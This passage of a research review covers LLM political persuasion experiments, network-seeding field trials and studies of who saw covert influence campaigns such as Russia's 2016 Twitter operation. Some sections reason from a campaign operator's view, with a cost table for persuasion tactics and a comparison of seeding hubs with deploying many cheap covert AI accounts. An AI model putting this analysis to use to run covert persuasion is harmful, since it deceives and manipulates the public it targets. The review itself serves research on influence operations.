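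Two earlier papers on written messages also disagree. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that personalized ChatGPT messages had more influence than generic ones, across seven small studies totaling 1,788 people. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage for political messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's demographic attributes, though both tailored and generic messages were persuasive. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that this result doesn't rule out effective personalization, since they had tested one model and one way of instructing it.

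On balance, the evidence suggests that using personal data makes political persuasion slightly more effective. The UK experiments estimated this gain far more precisely than the smaller studies did, and they tested several methods. They may understate how much personal data helps ordinary posts, because a model in a conversation can learn a person's views from their replies even without such data, while a post can't. But the 2024 test of written political messages found no sign of a larger benefit. Matching messages to psychological profiles, which Matz and colleagues studied, might work better than matching them to demographics.

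### Who moves further

Initial opinion made the clearest difference. In the UK experiments, people who disagreed with the model at the start moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points in the US election. Part of this pattern arises because someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

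People still responded to views far from their own, contrary to what some models of opinion change assume. In the Massachusetts experiment, arguments for legalizing psychedelics raised support among strong opponents by about 15 points relative to a control group. Arguments against legalization lowered support among strong supporters by only about 6 points. These groups were small, with 99 and 209 people, and the margins of error overlap.

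A campaign that wanted to raise turnout would choose different people. Lin and colleagues found that, among US participants not already certain to vote, those who talked to a model supporting their own candidate gave a stated likelihood of voting 4–5 points higher than those whose model supported the opponent. Among those already certain to vote, the difference was less than 1 point. The Canadian experiment found no significant overall effect on turnout.

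Party differences are harder to interpret. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model always argued against the participant's existing view. Depending on the model, conversations moved 17–26% of people to the liberal side but only 8–12% to the conservative side, relative to the control group. Conservatives may be easier to persuade, the models may argue better for liberal positions, or the two issues may be unusual. An operator usually knows which side it wants to promote, so it needs to compare how people respond to the same argument. This experiment doesn't provide that comparison because the two groups heard opposite arguments.

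Lin and colleagues also used a machine-learning method to look for other characteristics that predicted larger effects. The strongest predictor in Canada was trust in AI, and effects were larger among people who trusted it more. In Poland it was age, and effects were smaller among older people. Both analyses also included education and political interest. Because the analyses were exploratory and found different leading predictors, neither gives an operator a dependable rule for choosing whom to target.

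More recent evidence suggests that trust makes a modest difference. *Just the Facts* (2026) pooled three experiments, with 2,594 people, on AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect was 2.1 points larger for each additional point on the trust scale, but belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust.

Susceptibility can also change with the situation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two experiments with 3,208 people that warnings also reduced persuasion. Covert accounts might avoid both effects as long as people took them for ordinary users.

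There is less evidence on education and political knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded both and used them for personalization, but in their main results they separate participants only by initial opinion.

### Paid attention and isolated participants

The effect a campaign can expect to have on a person has two parts:

expected opinion change = probability of exposure × effect of exposure

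These experiments estimate only the effect of exposure. The researchers paid participants and showed them the message, so almost everyone in the treatment groups saw it. On a platform, most people could scroll past. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up long political discussions with AI outside a survey, and those who did might be unusually interested in politics. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a covert account hides its purpose.

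The researchers also recruited participants individually, so the experiments did not measure whether people passed the message on, heard it again from someone they trusted, or heard a friend dispute it. A well-connected person who moves 5 points could matter more to a campaign than an isolated person who moves 15. The experiments also do not show how much a tenth exposure adds to the first nine. Chen and colleagues leave the effect of flooding social media with AI-generated content to future research.

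### Cheap reach or careful selection

If people don't pass the message on, a campaign's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average effect per person. With a fixed budget, an improvement is worthwhile only if it raises the average effect by a larger percentage than it raises the cost per person. The table applies this rule to the averages from Hackenburg and colleagues.

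| Choice | Effect without it | Effect with it | Largest increase in cost per person worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalize the conversation | 8.5 | 8.9 | 5% |
| Tell the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Use a conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 52% |
| Reach only people who disagree | 9.4 | 15.2 | 62% |

Telling a model to use facts costs almost nothing, so an operator would have little reason not to. Selecting people who disagree is worthwhile if their views are easy to observe, for example from the politicians they follow. But if identifying them doubled the cost per person, the campaign could spend the same money to reach either 10,000 people of all views, producing 94,000 points of opinion change in total, or 5,000 opponents, producing 76,000. Opponents may also be slower to pass the message on, as they were in the simulation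 by Orlando and colleagues.

Apart from initial opinion, none of these differences between people looks large and reliable enough to justify spending much on choosing whom to target. An operator would usually do better to reach more people cheaply. Exposure would still be uneven, because heavy users and people with many ties are often the easiest to reach. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, the most exposed 1% of users saw on average more than 200 times as much of the campaign as everyone else did. People in these experiments differed far less in how easily they were persuaded, so whom a campaign influences probably depends more on who sees it than on who is easiest to persuade.

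## Field experiments on spreading information through central people

Unlike the persuasion experiments, field experiments on seeding can measure what happens when someone who has heard a message talks to their neighbours. Researchers give information or a product to a few people in each village or building, vary how they choose those people, and later measure what everyone else knows or does. Starting with well-connected people sometimes helped, but the gains were modest and some trials found none. Most of the trials measured adoption instead of exposure, so they are better evidence of who acted on a message than of who heard it.

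### How news of a loan spread

In 2007 an Indian microfinance lender, which makes small loans to people with little access to banks, began to enter villages in the southern state of Karnataka. It relied on word of mouth, inviting teachers, shopkeepers and leaders of savings groups in each village to a private meeting and asking them to spread the news. For *The Diffusion of Microfinance* (2013), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues had already mapped the villages' social networks by asking people about 12 kinds of contact, such as whose homes they visited and who would lend them rice or kerosene. The lender eventually reached 43 of the mapped villages.

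The lender chose the leaders by occupation and knew nothing about the networks, so the leaders happened to be central in some villages and marginal in others. This was not an experiment, because nobody assigned the leaders at random, but the comparison between villages is fair if the leaders' centrality was unrelated to how much people wanted loans.

To compare the leaders, the researchers used a measure they called diffusion centrality. It assumes that everyone who has heard some news tells each contact with probability *q* in each of *T* rounds:

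diffusion centrality = sum over rounds t = 1 to T of (q^t × number of t-step routes that start at the person)

Suppose A, B and C are all friends, D is friends only with C, *q* is 0.5 and there are two rounds. News that starts with C has three one-step routes and five two-step routes, so people hear it 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.75 times in total. If it starts with D, they hear it 1.25 times. The measure includes routes that double back and counts a person twice if they hear the news twice, so it is closer to the number of exposures than to the number of people reached.

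Loan take-up was 10.7 percentage points higher in villages whose leaders were at the 90th percentile of diffusion centrality than in villages whose leaders were at the 10th. The number of ties the leaders had did not predict take-up.

The researchers estimated that, in each round, a household that had taken a loan told a given neighbour the news with a probability of 35%, while an informed household that had not taken one did so with a probability of 5%. For someone with one friend among the leaders, this implies a 95% chance of hearing the news from that friend within seven rounds if the friend took a loan, and a 30% chance otherwise. Households without loans still mattered because there were so many of them. If they had not passed on the news, the model's predicted take-up would fall from 20% to 14%. The independent cascade model assumes that only adopters pass a message on, so it would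 have missed much of the exposure in these villages.

Once a household knew about the loans, its decision to join did not detectably depend on whether the friends who told it had joined. Friends appear to have affected who heard about the loans more than what people decided about them. These estimates depend on the model, but it also predicted fairly well how take-up grew over time, even though the researchers had not fitted it to that data.

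### Asking villagers who spreads news

Mapping a network is expensive, so the same researchers tested whether they could instead ask people whom to start with. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2018) reports two randomized trials.

The first experiment took place in 213 villages in Karnataka. The researchers told three or five households in each village about a promotion in which anyone who made a free call would win cash or a phone, and encouraged them to tell others. They chose these households at random in a third of the villages, chose respected elders in another third, and in the rest chose "gossips", people whom a sample of up to 15 households had named as good at spreading news.

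The second trial covered 521 villages in the northern state of Haryana, where vaccination rates were low. The researchers asked six people in each village to promote monthly immunization camps. In some villages, they chose the six at random. In others, they asked 17 households who was good at spreading news, whom people trusted, or who was both. Those who agreed to help received a text message and a phone call every month for a year.

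| Seeds | Calls per village, Karnataka | Children per monthly camp, Haryana |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| Respected elders | 6.9 | – |
| Trusted people | – | 19.9 |
| Trusted gossips | – | 20.5 |
| Gossips | 11.7 | 23.0 |

The Karnataka result is weaker than it looks from the averages. Chance could easily explain the difference between gossips and random households (p = 0.19). The evidence is better when the researchers compare villages where at least one seed was a gossip, sometimes by chance, with villages where none was. Having a gossip among the seeds produced 3.8 more calls, a 65% increase (p = 0.04). Half of the villages produced no more than three calls, while a few produced dozens, so the averages depend on those few. The researchers excluded one village with 106 calls, where a seed, a gossip they had picked at random, had put up posters.

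In Haryana, gossips raised attendance by 27%, a result at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Asking for trusted people seems to have added nothing. Their effect was about half as large and was not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the gossips' effect.

Villagers can identify good seeds even though they know little about the network. In the Karnataka villages, 47% of people couldn't guess whether two other villagers had a tie. Banerjee and colleagues show mathematically that someone who only counts how often they hear news that started with each person will, over time, rank everyone correctly by centrality. In 33 villages with full network data, the people whom villagers named had high diffusion centrality, even after accounting for their number of ties and whether they were leaders. But centrality did not explain all of their success in the raffle trial. Villagers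 may also have known who was talkative or whom others listened to, which an operator with only a map of ties would miss.

### Friends of random villagers

Friend nomination is an even simpler way to find central people. Researchers pick people at random, ask each to name their friends, and use one of those friends as a seed. The method relies on the friendship paradox to find people with more ties than average.

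Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tested three methods of choosing seeds, the people who receive a product first, in 32 villages in western Honduras with 5,773 participants. They introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water to 5% of each village. Each seed got the product and four tickets to give to people in other households. Those people could take a ticket to a shop and pay a small fee to get the product and four more tickets. The researchers tested each method in nine villages for each product.

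| Seeds | Average ties, compared with random seeds | Multivitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random villagers | 1.0 | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Nominated friends | 1.4 | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Villagers with the most ties | 2.2 | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Friend nomination helped with vitamins but made no difference for chlorine. For vitamins, the best-connected villagers did worse than randomly chosen ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that popular people are often friends with one another, so information seeded with all of them stays within their group and never reaches the edges of the village. The tickets may also have contributed, because a villager with twenty friends had the same four tickets as one with five, which removed much of the advantage of having many friends.

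The comparison of percentages treats tickets from the same village as independent, which they are not, so it overstates how certain the differences are. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, nominated friends still had an advantage over random people for the tickets that seeds handed out, but no clear advantage for the second wave of tickets, which went to friends of friends.

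Airoldi and Christakis (2024) later ran a much larger trial, reported in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited homes monthly for 22 months to teach families about pregnancy, newborn care and childhood illness. The researchers varied the share of households visited, from none to all, and chose the households either at random or by friend nomination. Two years after the start, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among everyone in the villages.

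For each outcome, they asked how many households the programme had to visit to get a result statistically indistinguishable from that of visiting all of them. Friend nomination required fewer households for 34 of the 117 outcomes, by an average of 7.4%. For example, to match the share of people who believed that fathers should go along to prenatal care, the programme had to visit 39% of households if they were chosen at random but only 32% if they were chosen by nomination. For the belief that women should be at least 18 when they first give birth, both methods required 32%.

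The programme had no detectable effect on 84 of the 117 outcomes, even among the families it visited. Those 84 include 22 of the 34 successes, which are hard to interpret because if visiting every household changes little, visiting a few will look just as good. For the other 12 successes, the average saving was larger, at 12.3%. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that received at least 15 visits, nomination did better for 93 of the 117 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.9%. Among families that got no visits, who are the best test of whether the information spread, the average saving was about 1.5% across nearly all the outcomes. The researchers note that the benefit was larger when the programme visited few households.

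Nomination helped more with things that were easy to change. This matches the earlier results for vitamins and chlorine. Villagers already valued vitamins, but they mostly used chlorine for laundry, and using it in drinking water took several steps.

### When people need to hear from several others

Friend nomination may have failed for chlorine because chlorine use spreads by complex contagion. If so, seeds spread across a village would each be too isolated to persuade anyone, however many friends they had.

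In Malawi, researchers trained lead farmers in 200 villages and tested whether their position in the network affected whether others took up a new technique, according to *Making Networks Work for Policy*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action. Banerjee and colleagues report that adoption fitted a model in which farmers need to hear from more than one person, and did not fit one in which a single contact is enough.

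A country-scale marketing experiment tested reinforcement more directly by randomly exposing people to one or two friends whom the company had encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) analysed the experiment and report support for complex contagion, although one might expect something as simple as a coupon to spread after a single contact.

One response is to choose seeds who already know each other. In *Algorithms for seeding social networks can enhance the adoption*, Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2022) tested this after mapping the ties of 2,491 women in 50 residential buildings in Mumbai. Depending on the building, they promoted iron-fortified salt, which helps prevent anaemia, to random women, to friends of random women, to pairs of a random woman and her friend, or to no one. Seeding friends and seeding pairs both increased adoption. A campaign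 that seeded pairs would expose people in small circles to its message more often, but would reach fewer people with the same number of seeds.

Position can also matter because prominent people signal what is normal. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) ran an experiment in 56 US schools that encouraged some students to take a public stand against conflict. Banerjee and colleagues say this was particularly effective when those students were "social referents", people whom others look to for cues about how to behave.

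### Whether a few more random seeds would do

Finding central people may be unnecessary if an organizer can add seeds. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) prove that, in the independent cascade model and for a broad range of random networks, either random seeding with a few extra seeds spreads a message further than the best possible seeds do, or even the best seeds don't spread it far.

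We can see why by flipping the coin for every tie in advance. Suppose that in a network of 1,000 people, the ties that succeed join 400 people into one large cluster and leave everyone else in tiny fragments. A single seed anywhere in the cluster reaches all 400. Well-chosen seeds will almost certainly include someone in the cluster, but five random seeds have a 92% chance of doing so and eight have a 98% chance, so knowing the network saves only a few seeds. If there is no large cluster, each seed reaches only its own fragment, and the best seeds are in the biggest fragments.

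In the first case, the same 400 people see the message whichever of them it starts with, so who is exposed depends on the network and hardly at all on the operator's choice of seeds.

In the second case, the sixteen-person example used for the seeding algorithms, no message travels more than one step. It takes six random seeds, with 7.6 expected adopters, to beat the 7 from the best two seeds. The best two expose only group A, while six random seeds expose an average of 58% of A and 56% of B. An operator who cares only about adoption might still regard the two plans as nearly equivalent.

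Banerjee and colleagues argue that the first case did not apply in Haryana. They read an earlier version of the argument as requiring that a single contact be enough, that the network be dense enough to form a large cluster, that news circulate for a long time, and that the number of seeds keep growing. As evidence against it, they cite a separate part of the vaccination project, which sent text reminders to a third or two thirds of the families who had already come to a camp. The reminders went to about 34 or 68 families per village, far more than the six or fewer gossips, but had no significant effect on attendance.

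This is weaker evidence than it looks. The reminders told parents about their own child's next vaccine, whereas the seeds had agreed in person to spread the word. If the reminders had no effect even on the parents who received them, the test is little help in judging how far a more effective message would have travelled from random starting points. In the Karnataka trial, which is more relevant, villages with five seeds did not produce significantly more calls than villages with three, so adding two seeds was not an obvious substitute for choosing better ones. But the number of calls varied so much that the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

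The second Honduran trial comes closest to measuring how many extra random seeds it takes to match central ones. The villages averaged 57 households, so for the belief about fathers and prenatal care, the difference between 39% and 32% is about four households per village. This supports the idea that a few more seeds can make up for the disadvantage of random seeding, at least compared with friend nomination. The trial does not show how many more would be needed to match the best possible seeds, which nomination only roughly approximates.

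Network maps also go out of date, sometimes because of the campaign itself. Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025) found in *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* that an education programme changed who interacted with whom. An organizer who chose later seeds from a pre-campaign map would then be relying on ties that no longer existed.

### Who heard and who missed out

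A trial in Mali gives the clearest evidence on who misses out when information starts with central people. For *Diffusion of Agricultural Information within Social Networks*, Beaman and Dillon (2017) trained four farmers in each of 52 villages to make compost. Men and women in Mali farm separate plots, so both needed the information. The trained farmers also received wall calendars with composting instructions to pass on to other households. A code on the back of each calendar showed which farmer it had come from.

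The researchers chose farmers at random in 23 villages, those with the most ties in 15, and those from households with high betweenness in 14. Households with high betweenness connect people who would otherwise be far apart in the network. About a month later, the researchers recorded who had a calendar and gave a ten-question test on composting. In the villages where farmers were chosen at random, the trained farmers scored 3 points higher than other people, so they had learned something they could pass on.

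The information did not spread far. People with a direct tie to a trained farmer in another household had about a 30% chance of getting a calendar. The chance was 9 percentage points lower for those with only an indirect connection, and people with no connection almost never got one. Knowledge of composting followed a similar pattern. Women were much less likely than men to receive a calendar. This was only partly because they were further from the trained farmers in the network, with 63% fewer direct contacts than men.

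Average knowledge was about the same whichever way the researchers chose the farmers, but women in the high-betweenness villages knew significantly less than women in either of the other groups.

This probably happened because the network positions of the women chosen as seeds differed between the groups of villages. A shortage of women does not explain it, because the design aimed for women to be about half the seeds in every group. In the villages that used number of ties, the researchers picked two households with the most ties in the women's network and two with the most in the men's. For betweenness, they combined the ties of everyone in a household and then trained a randomly chosen man or woman from it. A household could therefore qualify because of the men's contacts, and later data showed that the women trained in these villages had lower betweenness than those trained in the number-of-ties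 villages. The result is a real case of the problem Du and colleagues described, in which groups get equal shares of the seeds but unequal benefits.

The difference between the villages that used number of ties and the high-betweenness villages could partly reflect the year, because all of the first group took part in 2010 and all of the second in 2011. Random villages took part in both years, but only eight did so in 2011. Beaman and Dillon also caution that their results may reflect central people in general, and the other traits such people have, more than betweenness in particular.

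No other trial reports such a clear result by group, but several give reasons to expect one. In Haryana, gossips were wealthier and better educated than randomly chosen heads of household. Only 12–13% of the gossips were women, though this was slightly more than among the random seeds. When villagers were asked whom they trusted, they named older people, fewer women and fewer members of the Scheduled Castes, who have historically faced severe discrimination. Asking people whom they trust can therefore produce a less representative group than asking them who talks a lot.

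The choice of seeds matters most where groups have few ties to each other. Banerjee and colleagues point out that in a village divided by caste, people tend to name central members of their own caste and overlook those of others. They add that the news then stays mostly within the seeds' castes. They recommend asking for names in every caste or hamlet and choosing seeds from each, which is in effect a fairness rule that needs no algorithm.

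In Honduras, Airoldi and Christakis found larger spillovers from better-educated households, which in this region meant that at least one member had reached fourth grade. Of 44 health practices, 11 showed a spillover from households one tie away and 10 showed one from further away. Some information reached friends of friends, but for most practices they detected no spread.

### From village volunteers to covert accounts

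In most of these trials, the seeds were willing, knew the people around them in person, and spread something useful. A covert campaign on a social network differs in all three respects. Some of these differences would make seeding central people more effective, and others would make it less effective.

Seeding probably looked more effective in these experiments than it would be for an influence operation, because the seeds were willing to help. In Haryana, about 82% of the people the researchers approached agreed to help, and those who agreed received reminders for a year. A popular user who sees a campaign's message has made no such agreement and may ignore it. Fake accounts will post whatever the operator wants, but they start without friends and have to build the connections that village seeds already had.

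Personal acquaintance probably made people more receptive too. The Haryana trial did not compare neighbours with strangers, since villagers chose among people they already knew. Its finding that trusted seeds did no better than gossips therefore doesn't show that trust is unimportant. An unfamiliar account may be less persuasive, but its posts can still appear in the feeds of people who don't trust it, so the lack of trust should reduce adoption more than exposure.

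How a message spreads depends on its content. People had good reason to tell friends about cheap vitamins or a prize, and no rival group was urging them not to. Political messages divide their audience, so they are more likely to stay within a sympathetic group, which would concentrate exposure there. But sharing a post takes far less effort than composting or purifying water. In the Honduran trials, choosing seeds well helped more when the change was easy, so the results for vitamins and simple knowledge are probably a better guide to how a political slogan would spread than the result for chlorine. A campaign that asks people to join a protest would be more like the chlorine case.

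Hubs are also much smaller in village networks than on online platforms. The best-connected villagers in the first Honduran trial had only 2.2 times as many ties as randomly chosen villagers, and they talked to people one at a time or handed out four tickets each. On a platform, one account can have thousands of times as many followers as another and reach them with a single post. So choosing hubs should increase reach much more online than it did in the villages, and exposure would depend more on a few accounts.

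Lower costs, however, could make targeting less worthwhile. Each seed in the second Honduran trial required 22 months of home visits, so needing even a few fewer seeds was valuable. If AI makes additional accounts cheap, an operator could start in many places at once and would have less reason to look for the best ones. AI also makes it cheaper to map a network, but that helps only if the map identifies seeds that are much better than random ones, and the field evidence for this is mixed. If a message spreads easily, random seeding would mostly expose the people who are easiest to reach through the network. If it doesn't, exposure would depend on where the seeds are, and thousands of scattered accounts would spread it more evenly than a few hubs.

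## Who saw past campaigns on real platforms

During Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election, a few users saw its posts very often and most saw them rarely or never. Studies of false news on Twitter have found a similar pattern, with exposure heaviest among older, conservative users who follow politics closely. People, not AI, ran the Russian campaign, so its results are a baseline for AI-run campaigns but can't predict who would see them. It is also unclear how much of the concentration came from the campaign's targeting, users' own choices or the platform's ranking of posts.

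### Linking survey answers to Twitter feeds

The Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) worked out who could have seen those accounts' posts. They started with 1,496 Americans who had answered political surveys by the polling firm YouGov and agreed to share their Twitter account details. They identified the accounts each person followed and collected everything those accounts posted in the eight months before the 2016 US election, which came to 1.2 billion posts across all respondents. They then searched the posts for material from accounts that Twitter had attributed to foreign influence campaigns.

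The method measures potential exposure. It counts a campaign post if an account the person followed published or retweeted it, even if the person never scrolled far enough to see it. It also depends on Twitter's list of campaign accounts, and the company has not explained in detail how it identified them.

The researchers found 786,634 potential exposures to campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Venezuela, 86% of them to Russia's. They estimate that 63% of American Twitter users, or about 32 million people, had at least one post from the Russian campaign in their feeds. By election day, 75–80% of exposures to these posts came through retweets, mainly by ordinary users passing them on to their followers. A list of the Russian accounts' own followers would therefore miss most of the audience.

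### The most exposed 1%

One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian campaign, and 10% accounted for 98%. To compare a person in the top 1% with the average person outside it, we divide each group's share of exposures by its share of people:

(70% ÷ 1%) ÷ (30% ÷ 99%) ≈ 230

A person in the top 1% therefore had about 230 times as many exposures as the average person outside it. The gap with a typical user was even wider, because the next 9% of respondents accounted for most of the remaining exposures. If we apply these shares to the total count, people in the top 1% averaged about 32,000 Russian posts each in their feeds over the eight months, or roughly 140 a day. People in the bottom 90% averaged about ten each in the whole period. The top 1% of this sample is only 15 people, though, so another sample could have given a noticeably different figure.

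Exposure to political posts is normally somewhat concentrated, because some people follow far more political accounts than others. Among the same respondents, the top 1% accounted for 37% of exposures to politicians' posts and 24% of exposures to posts from national news media. Exposure to the Russian campaign was much more concentrated. Among the Russian accounts, 1% supplied 89% of the campaign's posts in respondents' feeds.

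People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. The difference remained after Eady and colleagues adjusted for demographics and social media use. They found no similarly high exposure among strong Democrats.

Even at its height, the campaign made up a small part of the political content in people's feeds. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts.

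### Whether the exposure changed minds

The survey asked the same people about their views in April 2016 and again just before the election, and YouGov later asked how they voted. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes.

For 17 of 18 outcomes on issues and polarization, the researchers could rule out a relationship with exposure larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be 6 points, so the test could miss smaller shifts. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. The top of that interval is close to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but the estimate applies to Twitter users, who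 were only about a fifth of American adults.

The null result applies mainly to the people who received most of the posts, many of whom already supported Trump. In the persuasion experiments, messages had larger effects on people who disagreed with them, so the same posts might have had more effect on a different audience. Counting posts that people never saw also adds noise, which could hide a real relationship.

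Eady and colleagues acknowledge that exposure was not random, so their estimates may not be causal. They studied only Twitter and did not examine other forms of interference, such as hacking. They also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which could have damaged trust in elections.

### False news and the people who spread it

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records. They counted a story as fake news, whether or not it was true, if it came from a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial processes that ensure accuracy. This definition excludes false stories in reputable newspapers.

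One percent of the voters accounted for 80% of potential exposures to these sources, so on average each had about 400 times as many as a voter outside the group. But the median member of this group had almost 4,700 political links in their feed every day, compared with 49 for the median voter in the study. Someone who read Twitter for 16 hours a day would have about 12 seconds for each of those 4,700 links. What people actually saw may therefore have been less concentrated than their potential exposures.

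Grinberg and colleagues set these extreme accounts aside to study the other 99%. On average, these people had 204 potential exposures to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign. If they saw 5% of what was in their feeds, they would have seen about ten of these. Age and the amount of political content in a person's feed were the strongest predictors of a high proportion of fake news. People with ten times as many political links in their feeds had about 20 times as many links from fake news sources. Fake news sources supplied at least 5% of political links for 16.3% of people on the right and 2.5% of those on the left.

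Sharing was even more concentrated than exposure. About 16 accounts, or 0.1% of the total, made 80% of the shares. Grinberg and colleagues suspected that many of these accounts were partly automated, since the median one tweeted 71 times a day.

A later study had enough of these "supersharers" to describe them properly. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, made 80% of the fake news shares. Their average age was 58, 17 years above the panel average. They were 59% women and 64% Republicans, and were overrepresented in Florida, Arizona and Texas. The people most exposed in 2016 were also older and more conservative, but men were slightly more exposed than women.

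Most supersharers seem to have been real people retweeting by hand. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimate that at most 7.1% were bots, and supersharers posted at similar times to other users. On average, three quarters of a supersharer's posts were retweets. Treating a high posting rate as proof of a fake account would therefore misclassify many real people.

Supersharers were also well connected. The median supersharer ranked at the 86th percentile on a measure that adds up how many ties a person's contacts have. About 5.2% of registered voters on Twitter followed at least one supersharer, compared with an estimated 3.4% of American users who followed a Russian campaign account in 2016. Supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. But only 22% of the voters in the top tenth for fake news exposure followed a supersharer, so most of that group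 must have got their fake news from other accounts.

### A motivated fringe

Budak and colleagues argue that exposure to false and extremist content is concentrated among a narrow fringe of people who want to see it. The table shows figures from their review alongside those from the two 2016 Twitter studies. The last column compares the average person in the most exposed group with the average person outside it.

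| Content | Most exposed group | Share of exposure | Ratio per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News media posts, Twitter, 2016 | 1% | 24% | 31 | Eady and colleagues |
| Politicians' posts, Twitter, 2016 | 1% | 37% | 58 | Eady and colleagues |
| Russian campaign, Twitter, 2016 | 1% | 70% | 230 | Eady and colleagues |
| Fake news sources, Twitter, 2016 | 1% | 80% | 400 | Grinberg and colleagues |
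| Extremist channels, YouTube, 2020 | 6.3% | 79.8% | 59 | Budak and colleagues |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, US, 2016–2019 | Under 1% | 85% | Over 560 | Budak and colleagues |

The YouTube ratio is lower partly because the group is larger. The ratio within its top 1% could be much higher.

There is good evidence that audiences seek out some of this material. People who watched extremist YouTube channels were more likely to have previously expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites. When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline in 2021, its users turned to similar sites, and their total consumption of fringe content did not detectably fall.

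This explanation fits a covert campaign less well, because users did not knowingly choose to follow it. People who followed a fake American persona did not know that it belonged to a Russian operation. Most exposures came through retweets by other accounts, which users had chosen to follow, perhaps because they liked similar content.

Averages don't show the fringe that Budak and colleagues are most concerned about. Facebook estimated that Russian content reached as many as 126 million Americans, yet it made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Neither number shows whether some people saw it every day. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect more exposure elsewhere, because platforms moderate less there and some countries lack reliable news media.

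### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

Many newer studies count only posts or shares, which can be a misleading guide even to what people click. Budak and colleagues cite a US study of Facebook in which fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links with at least 100 public shares, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) comes closer to measuring exposure. Its participants donated lists of the public pages and groups they followed, and the researchers collected 193 million posts from them. Users aged 55 and over had significantly more political content available than those aged 18–24, and the political leaning of the available content differed sharply between racial groups. The study covers political content in general, so it suggests which users a campaign run through pages and groups would reach most, but it doesn't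 show that any campaign reached them.

*Friends as Sensors* (2026) compared impression counts on X, formerly Twitter, for a random sample of users and for "sensors", well-connected users found through the friendship paradox. Among users who mainly shared right-leaning news, impressions per post rose for sensors between June and October 2024 but fell slightly for the random sample. An auditor who monitored only well-connected accounts would have reported a trend that ordinary accounts didn't share. Impression counts don't identify the viewers, so they can't show how concentrated exposure was.

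*Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) reports that 27% of the 63,744 users who posted on Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, around the 2024 election shared an election rumour. That percentage excludes people who read without posting. Post counts can be just as hard to interpret. In 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported on a Clemson University study of 61 accounts affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard that had made 59,403 original posts on X. The accounts potentially reached millions of users, but the study described their reach as relatively limited.

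In *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined how Iranian narratives spread on Bluesky during the war in early 2026. The researchers analysed 9,012 posts that 19 suspicious accounts wrote or reposted between 28 February and 31 March. They chose accounts that behaved like those in known Iranian operations, but do not claim that Iran controlled them.

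Two of the 19 accounts received most of the attention, with 5,489 and 5,301 reposts, and the next most reposted account had 2,470. The leading account's reposts came from 3,048 users, or fewer than two each, while another account's 2,268 reposts came from only 587 users, or almost four each. These figures show concentration among the users who reposted the material, not among those who saw it. The report estimates that 293,666 users viewed the most divisive posts but does not give the number of those posts each user saw.

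CSIS also found that the accounts' audiences formed 15 communities with few links between them. This is probably due in part to how the researchers drew the network, because they linked ordinary users to the 19 accounts but left out ties among ordinary users. Most communities in such a network will form around one or two of the accounts, even if members of different communities follow one another. The result is therefore weak evidence that the narratives stayed within separate social groups.

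None of these newer studies covers TikTok or Telegram, and none reports what share of a campaign's exposures fell on its most exposed viewers.

### Most posts travel one step or none

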